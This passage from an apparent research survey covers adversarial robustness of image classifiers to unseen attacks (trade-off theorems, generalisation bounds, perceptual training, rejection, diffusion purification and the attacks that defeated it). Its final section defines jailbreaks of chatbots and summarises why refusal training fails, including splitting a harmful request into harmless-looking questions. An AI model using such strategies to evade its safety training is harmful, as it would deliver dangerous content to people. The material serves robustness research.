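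### Pixel changes against small shifts and rotations

Theorem 2 replaces the L1 attacker with one who rotates or shifts the picture slightly. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels. As a technical change, they also let the strong feature follow a normal distribution with mean y. The weak features are interchangeable, so the attacker gains nothing by moving them and can only benefit from moving the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

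If a classifier looks for the strong feature at its usual position, it will find a weak feature there after a shift. Ignoring all 49 positions makes a classifier robust to every shift, but it then relies entirely on weak features, which the L-infinity attacker can reverse. The proof shows that, for large N, a classifier also can't find the strong feature by searching the 49 positions, because one unusual value is hard to detect among many random ones, and its statistical effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

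A single classifier's average error over the two attacks is therefore at least one half minus a term of order 1/√N. For α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% against the pixel attack and another has an error below 10% against the shifts. Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that no single classifier can average below about 42.5%.

### What this says about real images

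Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that today's networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features.

The conflict between attacks is much smaller in real networks than in the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against both L-infinity and L1 attacks kept 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose the worse of the two for each image. The best specialist networks scored 71.0% against L-infinity attacks and 66.2% against L1 attacks, so without a conflict a single network could have reached 66.2%. The conflict therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points. People recognise photographs after either kind of change, so features that survive both presumably exist. The theorems prove that a trade-off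 can come from the data rather than a flaw in training, but they don't prove that photographs are data of that kind.

Tramèr and Boneh examined the first layer of an MNIST classifier trained against L-infinity attacks and found filters that respond only to the part of a pixel's value above a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so changing them by less than 0.3 never crosses a threshold. These filters defend very well against the training attack, but they don't help against an attacker who raises a few background pixels well above 0.3.

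The thresholds also make gradient-based tests misleading. Below a threshold the gradient is zero, so a gradient search has no information about which pixels to raise. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 attacks with projected gradient descent, but 14.0% under an L2 attack that doesn't use gradients. A tester who ran only the gradient search would have concluded that the robustness from L-infinity training carried over to L2.

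### Attackers who combine attacks

The attackers above use one type of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who combines two types, using a fraction β of one attack's limit and 1 − β of the other's.

Mixing Lp attacks in this way doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a full L-infinity change lowers the score by 3 and a full L1 change lowers it by 5. Half of each lowers it by 4, and no split lowers it by more than 5. A linear classifier that is robust to the union of two Lp balls is therefore robust to all such mixtures, whatever the data. The same holds for a network that behaves linearly around each image.

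Rotations and shifts move features, whereas pixel changes add to them. In an example constructed by Tramèr and Boneh, a linear classifier gives an image a score of 1.1, and its answer flips if the score falls below 0. The worst pixel change and the worst shift each lower the score by 1, so neither works alone. But this shift moves the strong feature to a neighbouring position, which uses 2 of the attacker's 49 permitted positions. The attacker still has 47/49 of the pixel limit, enough to lower the score by another 0.96. The score falls to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86, and the classifier fails.

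An attacker who mixes Lp attacks can also do more damage than one who must choose a single type, if the classifier isn't linear. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with an L-infinity limit of 1.5η and an L1 limit of 3, in which a non-linear classifier has at most 35% error when the attacker must choose one type. A mixing attacker can use two thirds of the L-infinity limit to move the average of every weak feature to zero, and one third of the L1 limit to set the strong feature to zero. Nothing in the altered example then depends on its class, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

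Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) object in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that sharing one limit between two attacks restricts the attacker for no good reason. Their attacker rotates and shifts the image up to the full spatial limit, then changes its pixels up to the full L-infinity limit. They argue that this is fair because people can't tell the resulting images from images that were only rotated. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for networks trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image. The two studies used different training methods and tests, so only comparisons within a row are very informative.

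| Attacks | Images | Study | Attacker picks one | Attacker mixes, sharing one limit | Attacker uses both in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity and L1 | CIFAR-10 | Tramèr and Boneh | 61.1 | 58.0 | |
| L-infinity and rotation/shift | CIFAR-10 | Tramèr and Boneh | 65.7 | 56.0 | |
| L-infinity and rotation/shift | MNIST | Tramèr and Boneh | 83.8 | 62.6 | |
| L-infinity and rotation/shift | CIFAR-10 | Rowe and colleagues | 49.9 | | 14.3 |
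| L-infinity and rotation/shift | MNIST | Rowe and colleagues | 91.3 | | 44.5 |

Mixing L-infinity with L1 hurts these networks little, as the linear theory predicts, but adding a rotation hurts them a lot. Rowe and colleagues also prove that in the setting with one strong feature, no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against their attacker, although a linear classifier can get more than 99% of unaltered examples right. In the theorem, the attacker can move the strong feature to an eighth of all positions, which on a grid the size of a CIFAR-10 image is 128 positions, or a shift of about 5 pixels each way. Rowe and colleagues add that deep networks may do better than linear ones.

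Robust accuracy against a union of named attacks therefore still overstates protection against someone who combines them. Testing the combinations soon requires a lot of computation, since the eight core attacks in the later ImageNet-UA benchmark form 28 pairs before varying their order or strength.

### Bounding the loss of protection

The theorems above cover particular pairs of attacks. In 2022, Dai and colleagues asked more generally how much adversarial risk can rise when the attacker goes beyond the training attack.

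They write S for the source threat model, used in training, and T for the target threat model, used by the attacker. If T lies inside S, the attacker is weaker than the defender assumed, and the risk under S is an upper limit on the risk under T. They define an unforeseen adversary as one for which T strictly contains S. A new type of attack, such as warping, fits this definition if T is the union of the old attack and the new one. The same attack with a larger perturbation limit also fits. On CIFAR-10, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks adversarially trained at one perturbation limit degrade substantially when the attacker uses another.

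The developer measures risk under S on a finite collection of examples and wants to know the true risk under T. Dai and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

R(f, T) − R̂(f, S) = [ R(f, T) − R(f, S) ] + [ R(f, S) − R̂(f, S) ]

Here R̂ is the measured risk and R is the true risk. The last bracket is the ordinary error from limited data, and it shrinks with more data. The bracket before it is the threat-model generalisation gap, which more data alone does not remove.

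To bound this gap, they split the network f into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h over a threat model N is

V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

In words, for each image, find the two permitted variants whose features lie furthest apart, measure that distance, and average it over images. Theorem 4.2 then bounds the gap:

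R(f, T) − R(f, S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The constants ρ and σ limit how fast the loss can change with the network's output and how fast that output can change with the features. The proof takes three steps:

1. For one image, let x₁ be the worst variant in T and x₂ the worst in S. The gap for that image is the difference between their losses.
2. That difference is at most ρσ times the distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂).
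3. Because S lies inside T, both variants belong to T, so the distance between their features is at most the largest such distance within T. Averaging over images gives the bound.

A count of wrong answers jumps from 0 to 1 at a class boundary, so it has no finite ρ. The bound therefore applies to a smooth loss such as cross-entropy and does not directly limit robust accuracy.

The right-hand side depends on the variation over T, which the defender can't compute because T is unknown. Dai and colleagues address this with an expansion function s, which is increasing, starts at s(0) = 0, and satisfies s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T) for every feature extractor under consideration. If such a function exists, a defender who lowers variation over the known set S also lowers the upper bound on variation over T, and they built a training method on this idea. Assuming that the function exists amounts to assuming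 that features that change little under the known attack can't change very much under the unknown one.

That claim fails, for example, if the defender trains on no attack, so that S contains only the unaltered image. Every feature extractor then has zero variation over S, but many have large variation over T, so no function s with s(0) = 0 can bound the variation over T in terms of the variation over S. For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that a straight-line expansion function exists from one Lp ball to another, or to a union of two, provided that the extractor stretches no direction more than B times as much as any other, for a fixed B. But this line can be much steeper than necessary. If the attacker doubles the L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 images, the formula gives a slope of at least 110, although the variation of a linear extractor exactly doubles.

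For real networks, they estimated the line from measurements of 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks, then used it to predict losses under other attacks. The table covers two networks they trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255, one with high variation over that set of changes and one with low variation. For comparison, a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30.

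| Attack at test time | High variation (4.90): predicted limit | Measured loss | Low variation (0.98): predicted limit | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| L2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| Spatial warping | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |

Every predicted limit is worse than guessing, so none of them guarantees anything useful. The limits are still tighter for the low-variation network, and its measured losses are also lower against the larger L-infinity attack and the warping attack, which supports the idea that variation matters. For networks trained against L2 changes of 0.5 and tested at 1, the measured losses were above the predictions, 1.93 against 1.91 and 1.51 against 1.16. A true upper limit can't be exceeded, so these predictions were too low, possibly because the variation figures come from a search that can miss the largest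 distance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that nobody knows whether neural networks have an expansion function.

They also prove a tighter bound that explains which new attacks are hard. For each image, they measure the feature distance from each variant in T to the closest variant in S and take the largest of these distances. The gap is at most ρσ times the average of this largest distance over images. The bound is zero when S and T are the same, and large when the new attack pushes an image's features far from any that the training attacks could reach.

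*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that T contain S. Its bound compares any two attacks by adding how far each can move the network's final scores from those for the unaltered image. A defender can reduce the known attack's term, but the unknown attack's term remains unknown.

### Why the defender can't simply train on a bigger set

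If an unforeseen attack is one outside S, a defender using Lp balls cannot solve the problem by making S so large that little remains outside it. The earlier example of an MNIST ball containing both a 3 and an 8 suggests why. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) works out the consequences.

They study the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which they call an invariance adversarial example. A small change alters the true label, but the model keeps its old answer. Such a model is excessively invariant, meaning that it ignores changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that classifiers trained for Lp robustness are more vulnerable to these changes than undefended ones.

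For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. Under any Lp norm, some larger changes to a photograph keep its label the same. In one example, a change with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. If a defender sets the limit ε at or below ε*, an attacker can use changes larger than ε* that preserve the label. Setting ε above ε* instead trains the model to give some images the wrong label, such as goldfinch for the pineapple.

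A better measure of distance between images would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. With a perfect measure, every image of the same class as an image x would be closer to x than any image of another class, so a program could classify x by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

The researchers tested the effect on MNIST. Their program took a test digit, found the training digit of another class that was closest to it after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it within a limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on the same new label. The program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits when it could change a small number of pixels by any amount, about 26 pixels on average. It succeeded on 21 of 100 with an L-infinity limit of 0.3,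 and on 37 of 100 with a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 88% of those made at a limit of 0.4 succeeded.

The next table shows how often three models gave the same label as people on digits whose label had changed. Binary-ABS is a version of the MNIST classifier by Schott and colleagues.

| Altered digits | Undefended network | Network trained at L-infinity 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
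|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels changed freely | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| L-infinity limit 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity limit 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The defended models did worse than the undefended one in every row. The samples are small, and only the middle row stays inside the limit used to train the L-infinity network. Still, at a limit of 0.4, Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% but agreed with people on 8% of these digits.

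A proof of robustness doesn't help, because it covers the same set of changes. One MNIST model is proved to be at least 87% accurate under any L-infinity change up to 0.4. On all 100 digits that the program had altered at that limit, the model gave the original test label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But it matched the labels that people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer even after the picture has become a different digit.

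The harm from too much invariance also extends further beyond the training limit than the protection does. Tramèr and colleagues note that a model trained at a limit of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. But a model trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on label-changing examples made at 0.3 and above, and even models trained at limits below 0.1 showed the harm.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this weakness, because the dataset rarely contains the images on which such a model fails. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so crude features can predict the label and survive large pixel changes. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changing each pixel by up to 0.4 barely affects this count, though the count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

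The evidence is thinner for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task with models strongly robust to large changes, and they expect the same trade-off on other tasks once models become that robust. For CIFAR-10, they cite research showing that L-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, reliably fooled human labellers, and defences that aimed for robustness at 32/255. Rotating and shifting the training digits made the MNIST models agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

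## Can an image classifier be trained to withstand attacks it has not seen?

An image classifier can be trained to withstand unseen attacks to some extent. Several methods raise accuracy against such attacks, but the best of them still fail on most attacked photographs, and many lower accuracy on unaltered ones. A classifier trained on a very large Lp ball starts to ignore changes that matter, so researchers have tried other methods. They have trained on longer lists of attacks, measured the difference between pictures in a way closer to human perception, penalised unstable features and varied the training images. Other defences let the classifier decline to answer, or clean the image before classifying it.

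### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training a network on several types of attack. Both build one attacked version of each training image per attack type, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of types. The "max" scheme trains only on the version with the highest loss, which prepares the network for an attacker who picks the worst type for each image. The "avg" scheme trains on all the versions, which lowers the average error over the types.

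The table gives accuracy, in percent, against an attacker who may choose either of two attacks for each image.

| Network trained on | CIFAR-10, L-infinity or L1 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity or rotation/shift | MNIST, L-infinity or rotation/shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| The other attack only | 53.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, "avg" scheme | 59.4 | 65.2 | 82.9 |
| Both, "max" scheme | 61.1 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

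Training on both attacks helps a great deal, but the error is usually 5 to 10 points higher than that of networks trained and tested on a single attack. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that these networks memorise images because they can't learn features that withstand both attacks.

The schemes did much worse on MNIST with three attacks, L-infinity, L2 and L1. Separate networks resist each of these well, but a single network trained on all three reached only about 50% robust accuracy once the testers added attacks that don't use gradients. It had learned the same threshold filters as the network trained on L-infinity alone, which give gradient-based attacks no useful gradient to follow. Training encourages these filters because the gradient search finds no damaging L1 or L2 change, so the training loss falls as if the network were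 robust. The L-infinity network had a lower training loss against gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, which are robust only because their training settled on a solution with a higher loss. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several attack types, and they expect both to require a lot of computation.

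All these tests use attacks that were included in training. Training on more attacks helps less against those left out. In the first edition of ImageNet-UA, training on L-infinity and L2 together scored almost the same on unforeseen attacks as training on L2 alone. Kang and colleagues also paired L-infinity with elastic warping, but this never scored as high as training on moderate warping alone.

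Learning which changes to add to training images may make a classifier more robust to unseen attacks. Madaan and colleagues' Meta Noise Generator is a network that learns these changes so that the classifier resists several Lp attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this method on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, whose attacks lie outside the Lp family. They report a UA2, the average accuracy over eight unforeseen attacks, of 51.1%, compared with 21.4% for the best Lp-trained network.

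The 29.7-point gain is misleading, because the paper's detailed results list an L-infinity network at 39.8%, which reduces the gain over the best baseline in the same comparison to 11.3 points. The 21.4% baseline was trained against L2 changes of up to 2, yet it classifies 95.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 82.3% for a network trained at half that limit. Stronger adversarial training normally lowers this accuracy, so the training may have failed or the limit may be mislabelled. Elsewhere in the paper, an L2-trained network scores 45.8%, which would cut the gain to about 5 points. The noise generator does help, but plain L-infinity training on fifty million generated images, a thousand times more training data, helps as much. It reaches 51.5%, with higher accuracy on unaltered images (92.4% against 88.9%).

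### Training on every change a person would miss

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, 2020) replaced the list of attacks with a single set meant to contain every change too small for a person to notice. They write d* for how different two images look to people, and ε* for the threshold below which people can't tell the images apart. The set around an image x contains every image within ε* of x, as measured by d*.

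Nobody can compute d*, so they used a stand-in called LPIPS, which compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image:

1. Feed both images through an image classifier and record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes on.
2. Rescale the activations so that every position in the image counts equally within a layer, and large layers don't outweigh small ones.
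3. Join the results into one long list per image, φ(x). The distance is d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖, the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

The set of images within a given LPIPS distance has no simple shape, which makes it hard to pull an image back to the edge after each step, as projected gradient descent does. The strongest of their attacks, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, uses a penalty instead. It maximises

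loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, an image at distance 0.45 has no penalty, and one at distance 0.7 has a penalty of 2. The search adjusts λ until it finds a damaging image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with a faster version of this search.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against an attacker who could choose among L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks. The PAT network, which had trained on none of these attacks, kept 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L-infinity attacks. In a separate study, people rated how visible seven types of attack were, and LPIPS agreed well with their ratings.

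Dai and colleagues object that this isn't really a test on unforeseen attacks. The LPIPS attack is stronger than any of the five, and the set of images it can produce contains a large part of theirs. The five attacks were therefore unseen in training, but not unforeseen in Dai and colleagues' stricter sense. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves describe Lp and warping attacks as nearly contained in the perceptual set, and they exclude visible attacks such as a printed patch stuck onto the picture.

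The objection limits what the result proves, but PAT is still useful because a defender would want one set that covers many attacks. The larger problem is that PAT networks aren't very robust even inside their own set. On CIFAR-10, a PAT network trained with an LPIPS limit of 1 kept only 9.8% accuracy against the Lagrangian attack at a limit of 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the same attack reduced the most robust ImageNet classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy.

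The results also depend heavily on the training limit. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Dai and colleagues, PAT with a limit of 0.5 had 2.1% accuracy against the union of L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring attacks. Doubling the limit raised this to 27.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.6% to 71.6%. A defender who doesn't know which attacks will come has no obvious way to choose between these limits.

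### Penalising features that move

Variation regularisation, the training method that Dai and colleagues built on their bound, adds the variation of the network's features to the training loss for each image:

max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the largest distance between the features h of any two permitted variants. The trainer estimates this distance by running projected gradient descent on two copies of the image at once to push their features apart. In the main experiments, h is the network's final set of class scores.

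The table compares networks with and without the penalty, with values in percent. The union here includes the training attack, stronger L-infinity and L2 attacks, warping and recolouring.

| Images and training attack | Unaltered images | Training attack | Union of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 66.7 → 67.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
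| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), L-infinity | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L-infinity | 54.9 → 49.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 2.4 → 3.5 |

Accuracy against the training attack barely changes, so a tester who used only that attack would miss most of the benefit. Much of the CIFAR-10 gain is against warping, where accuracy rose from 4.4% to 18.6% for the L-infinity network and from 0.8% to 34.4% for the L2 network.

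The penalty lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks by about 10 points on unaltered images and raises it by about 10 on the union of attacks. Goodfellow proposed weighting such results by how often an attacker is present. By that measure, the penalty raises this network's overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about half of all inputs. For the L2 network, the threshold is about 22%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the lost accuracy and the extra computation.

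Adding variation regularisation to PAT with the smaller limit of 0.5 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against the union of four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. The resulting model is almost as robust as one trained using PAT with the larger limit, and over 13 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. However, accuracy against L-infinity attacks fell by about 7 points.

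Kaufmann and colleagues tested both methods on 100 ImageNet classes with eight attacks of their own, such as snow and overlaid polygons. Many of these attacks are plainly visible, so the test partly answers the objection that PAT is tested only on attacks from inside its own set.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L-infinity, limit 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
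| L2, limit 4800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

Kaufmann and colleagues give 22.6% as the best result from Lp training in their main text, which would put PAT 3.6 points ahead. Their detailed results give 25.0%, which cuts the lead to 1.2 points, although PAT is also 3.4 points more accurate on unaltered images. Adding the penalty raises the lead in UA2 to 4.5 points but lowers accuracy on unaltered images below that of the L2 network. PAT led L2 training by 20 points on the attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues chose, so most of its advantage disappears on attacks further from the set it trained on. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because Laidlaw and colleagues count the worst attack for each image, while UA2 averages over attacks.

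### More varied training images

Some gains come from changing the training images without modelling an attacker. PixMix, for example, blends training images with intricate patterns such as fractals. A CIFAR-10 network trained with PixMix alone reached a UA2 of only 15.0%, but Kaufmann and colleagues found that PixMix helps considerably when combined with L-infinity training.

| CIFAR-10 training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | UA2 (%) |
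|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, limit 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| The same with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L-infinity, limit 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| The same with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix improved both measures at both limits, which neither PAT nor variation regularisation did reliably. The network trained with PixMix at the smaller limit even beat the one trained without it at the larger limit on both measures. These results cover only small images and don't show whether the gain would hold against an attacker who picks the most effective of the eight attacks for each image.

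Other kinds of image mixing help little without adversarial training. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, raises the UA2 of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 1.6% to 6.1%. Newer networks gain more. With about 28 million parameters, ConvNeXt-V2 scores 9.8%, while its predecessor, which lacks the pretraining on unlabelled images and the extra normalising layer, scores 5.1%. With 198 million parameters, ConvNeXt-V2 scores 19.1% and its predecessor 10.6%. Kaufmann and colleagues see diminishing returns from size alone.

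### Letting the classifier decline to answer

The defences above aim to make the classifier label every altered image correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead train it to give altered images low confidence, so that the system can reject them. They criticise ordinary adversarial training for requiring full confidence everywhere in the ball of allowed changes. This gives the network no sensible behaviour to extend beyond the ball, and attacked images often lie just outside it.

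Their method changes the label that the network should learn for an attacked image. The target is a blend of the correct answer and an even spread over all K classes, and the blend depends on the size of the change δ:

target = λ(δ) · (correct class) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10 and ten classes, an unaltered image has λ = 1, and the target probability for the correct class is 1. For a change one tenth as large as the limit, λ is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so the target for the correct class is about 0.41. For a change half as large as the limit, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost exactly 0.1 for every class. The network is therefore trained to lower its confidence from 1 to 0.1 within the ball, and Stutz and colleagues found that its confidence stays low outside the ball. Half of the images in each training batch are unaltered,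 which keeps the network confident on those.

At test time, the system rejects any image whose highest probability falls below a threshold. The threshold is set to reject at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.

This also avoids one harm of large perturbation sets. Suppose the data consist of two points, 0 and ε, with different correct labels, and 60% of the data lie at 0. Each point lies in the other's perturbation ball, so ordinary adversarial training requires contradictory confident answers, and its error is at least 40%. Stutz and colleagues prove that their method can reach zero error here, because it trains the classifier to be unsure at the far edge of each ball instead of wrong.

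Many earlier defences that tried to detect attacked images failed once an attacker knew about the detector. Stutz and colleagues therefore redesigned the attacks to look for images on which the network is confidently wrong. They ran seven attacks per norm, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. They trained only on L-infinity changes, and report better robustness than standard adversarial training against larger L-infinity changes and against L2, L1 and L0 attacks. They also report better robustness to attacks that alter only the picture's frame and to attacks that start from noise, the kind that Sehwag and colleagues had used to fool adversarially trained networks with high confidence. Accuracy on unaltered images was higher too.

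The comparison with standard adversarial training is fair in one respect, because Stutz and colleagues also let those networks reject images. But rejection only helps if the system has a safe fallback. A copyright filter can send a doubtful video to a person, but a car that rejects an image of a stop sign has still missed the sign. An attacker who wants the car to miss it only has to lower the network's confidence enough to trigger a rejection.

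### Cleaning the image first

Purification changes the classifier's input without changing the classifier. PixelDefend, which Uesato and colleagues broke, was an early example. The best-known recent example is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time.

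1. Add a small amount of random noise to the incoming image. This should drown out the attacker's carefully chosen changes.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise, and with it whatever is left of the attack.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs information about the attack, so Nie and colleagues argue that the method defends against unseen attacks without retraining. By contrast, they say, PAT and similar methods lose a lot of performance in exchange for broader protection.

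It is hard to measure how well diffusion purifiers work because standard automated attacks fail on them. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons for this. The gradient can shrink to nothing or blow up as it passes through the long chain of cleaning steps. Storing the whole chain takes a lot of memory. The added noise also differs on every run, so the defence keeps changing as the attacker tries to beat it. Nie and colleagues had counted this randomness as a strength of the defence.

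All three are obstacles for the tester, so a low attack success rate may reflect them instead of real robustness. *DiffAttack* reports that an attack tailored to these obstacles succeeded. *ADBM* (2024) then tested DiffPure more rigorously and concluded that earlier papers, including the original, had overestimated its robustness. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), still calls DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defence for images, but describes attacks that break such defences by computing gradients through the full cleaning chain, one segment at a time to save memory. The survey also lists attacks that use a diffusion model to create the attacked image and that still work after purification. This is plausible because such an image already resembles what the purifier is meant to produce.

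*ADBM* proposes a successor to DiffPure and reports that it is much more robust to unseen attacks than adversarial training. This may be true, because adversarial training does so badly on unseen attacks that even a weakened purifier could beat it. But ADBM's scores come from its own designers, as DiffPure's first scores did, and DiffPure's scores fell when others built attacks for it.

### What the gains have in common

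Each of these defences relies on an assumption about the attack instead of knowledge of it. PAT assumes that people won't notice the change, and variation regularisation assumes that features which resist the known attack will resist the new one. Rejection assumes that unfamiliar changes leave the network unsure, and purification assumes that a little noise will mask them. These assumptions cover far more attacks than a single Lp ball does, which explains why the methods help at all. But an attacker can look for attacks that violate them. A visible patch lies outside the set of changes PAT covers, and an attacker can target a rejection threshold by searching for inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

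Absolute accuracy remains low. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best specialised training averages 29.5% across eight unforeseen attacks, at a distortion level where people still label about nine in ten attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the best comparable score is about 51%, which plain adversarial training also reaches with enough generated images. When an attacker could choose among only five attacks, a classifier trained with PAT labelled 32.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

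## What is the threat model when the input is free text?

Someone who defends an image classifier can specify which altered pictures the defence should handle, but nobody has found a useful way to do this for chatbots. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and writes its replies one token at a time. Developers then train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

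Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, state the attacker's task formally. Let R be a harmful request, f the model, and J a judge that decides whether a reply fulfils R. The attacker has to find any text P such that

J(f(P), R) = yes

An image attacker must choose an input from N(x), a set of images near x, but in this formula P can be any sequence of tokens. Only the judge uses R.

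### A request has no radius

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the limit on how much an attacker may change the input disappears for jailbreaks. If someone replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so researchers keep the altered picture close to the original. But bomb instructions are harmful whatever text produced them, so a jailbreaker has no reason to stay close to the original wording.

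Measuring the distance between two texts wouldn't help much in defining the threat model. Adding "not" can reverse a request's meaning, while translating the request changes every word but keeps the meaning. The attacker's input is what Gilmer and colleagues call content-constrained, meaning it can be anything that carries the request.

Researchers pick one way of writing requests, apply it to a list of requests, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which a judge decides the attack succeeded. A low rate is evidence only about that way of writing and the few versions tried, out of an unlimited number.

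The search for attacks is also less effective for text than for images, because words can't change by small amounts and no formula measures how harmful a reply is. Automated attacks instead optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens with an agreeable phrase. Rando and colleagues call this search extremely inefficient and close to random, and note that people still find better jailbreaks than programs do. Defenders therefore have no strong automated attack to train against, and usually train on jailbreaks that have already worked.

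It isn't clear which attacks should count as successful. If a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the reply is harmful, but the user has learned nothing.

Rando and colleagues also address the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not name the right class. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see almost no improvement against the worst ones. The paper's full title makes the stronger claim that the field is not making any progress.

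They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrow problems with exact definitions, such as the Lp ball in image research. The Lp ball made progress measurable, but defences fitted to it carried over poorly to other attacks. Jailbreak research studied realistic attackers from the start, and its measurements are vaguer as a result.

### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

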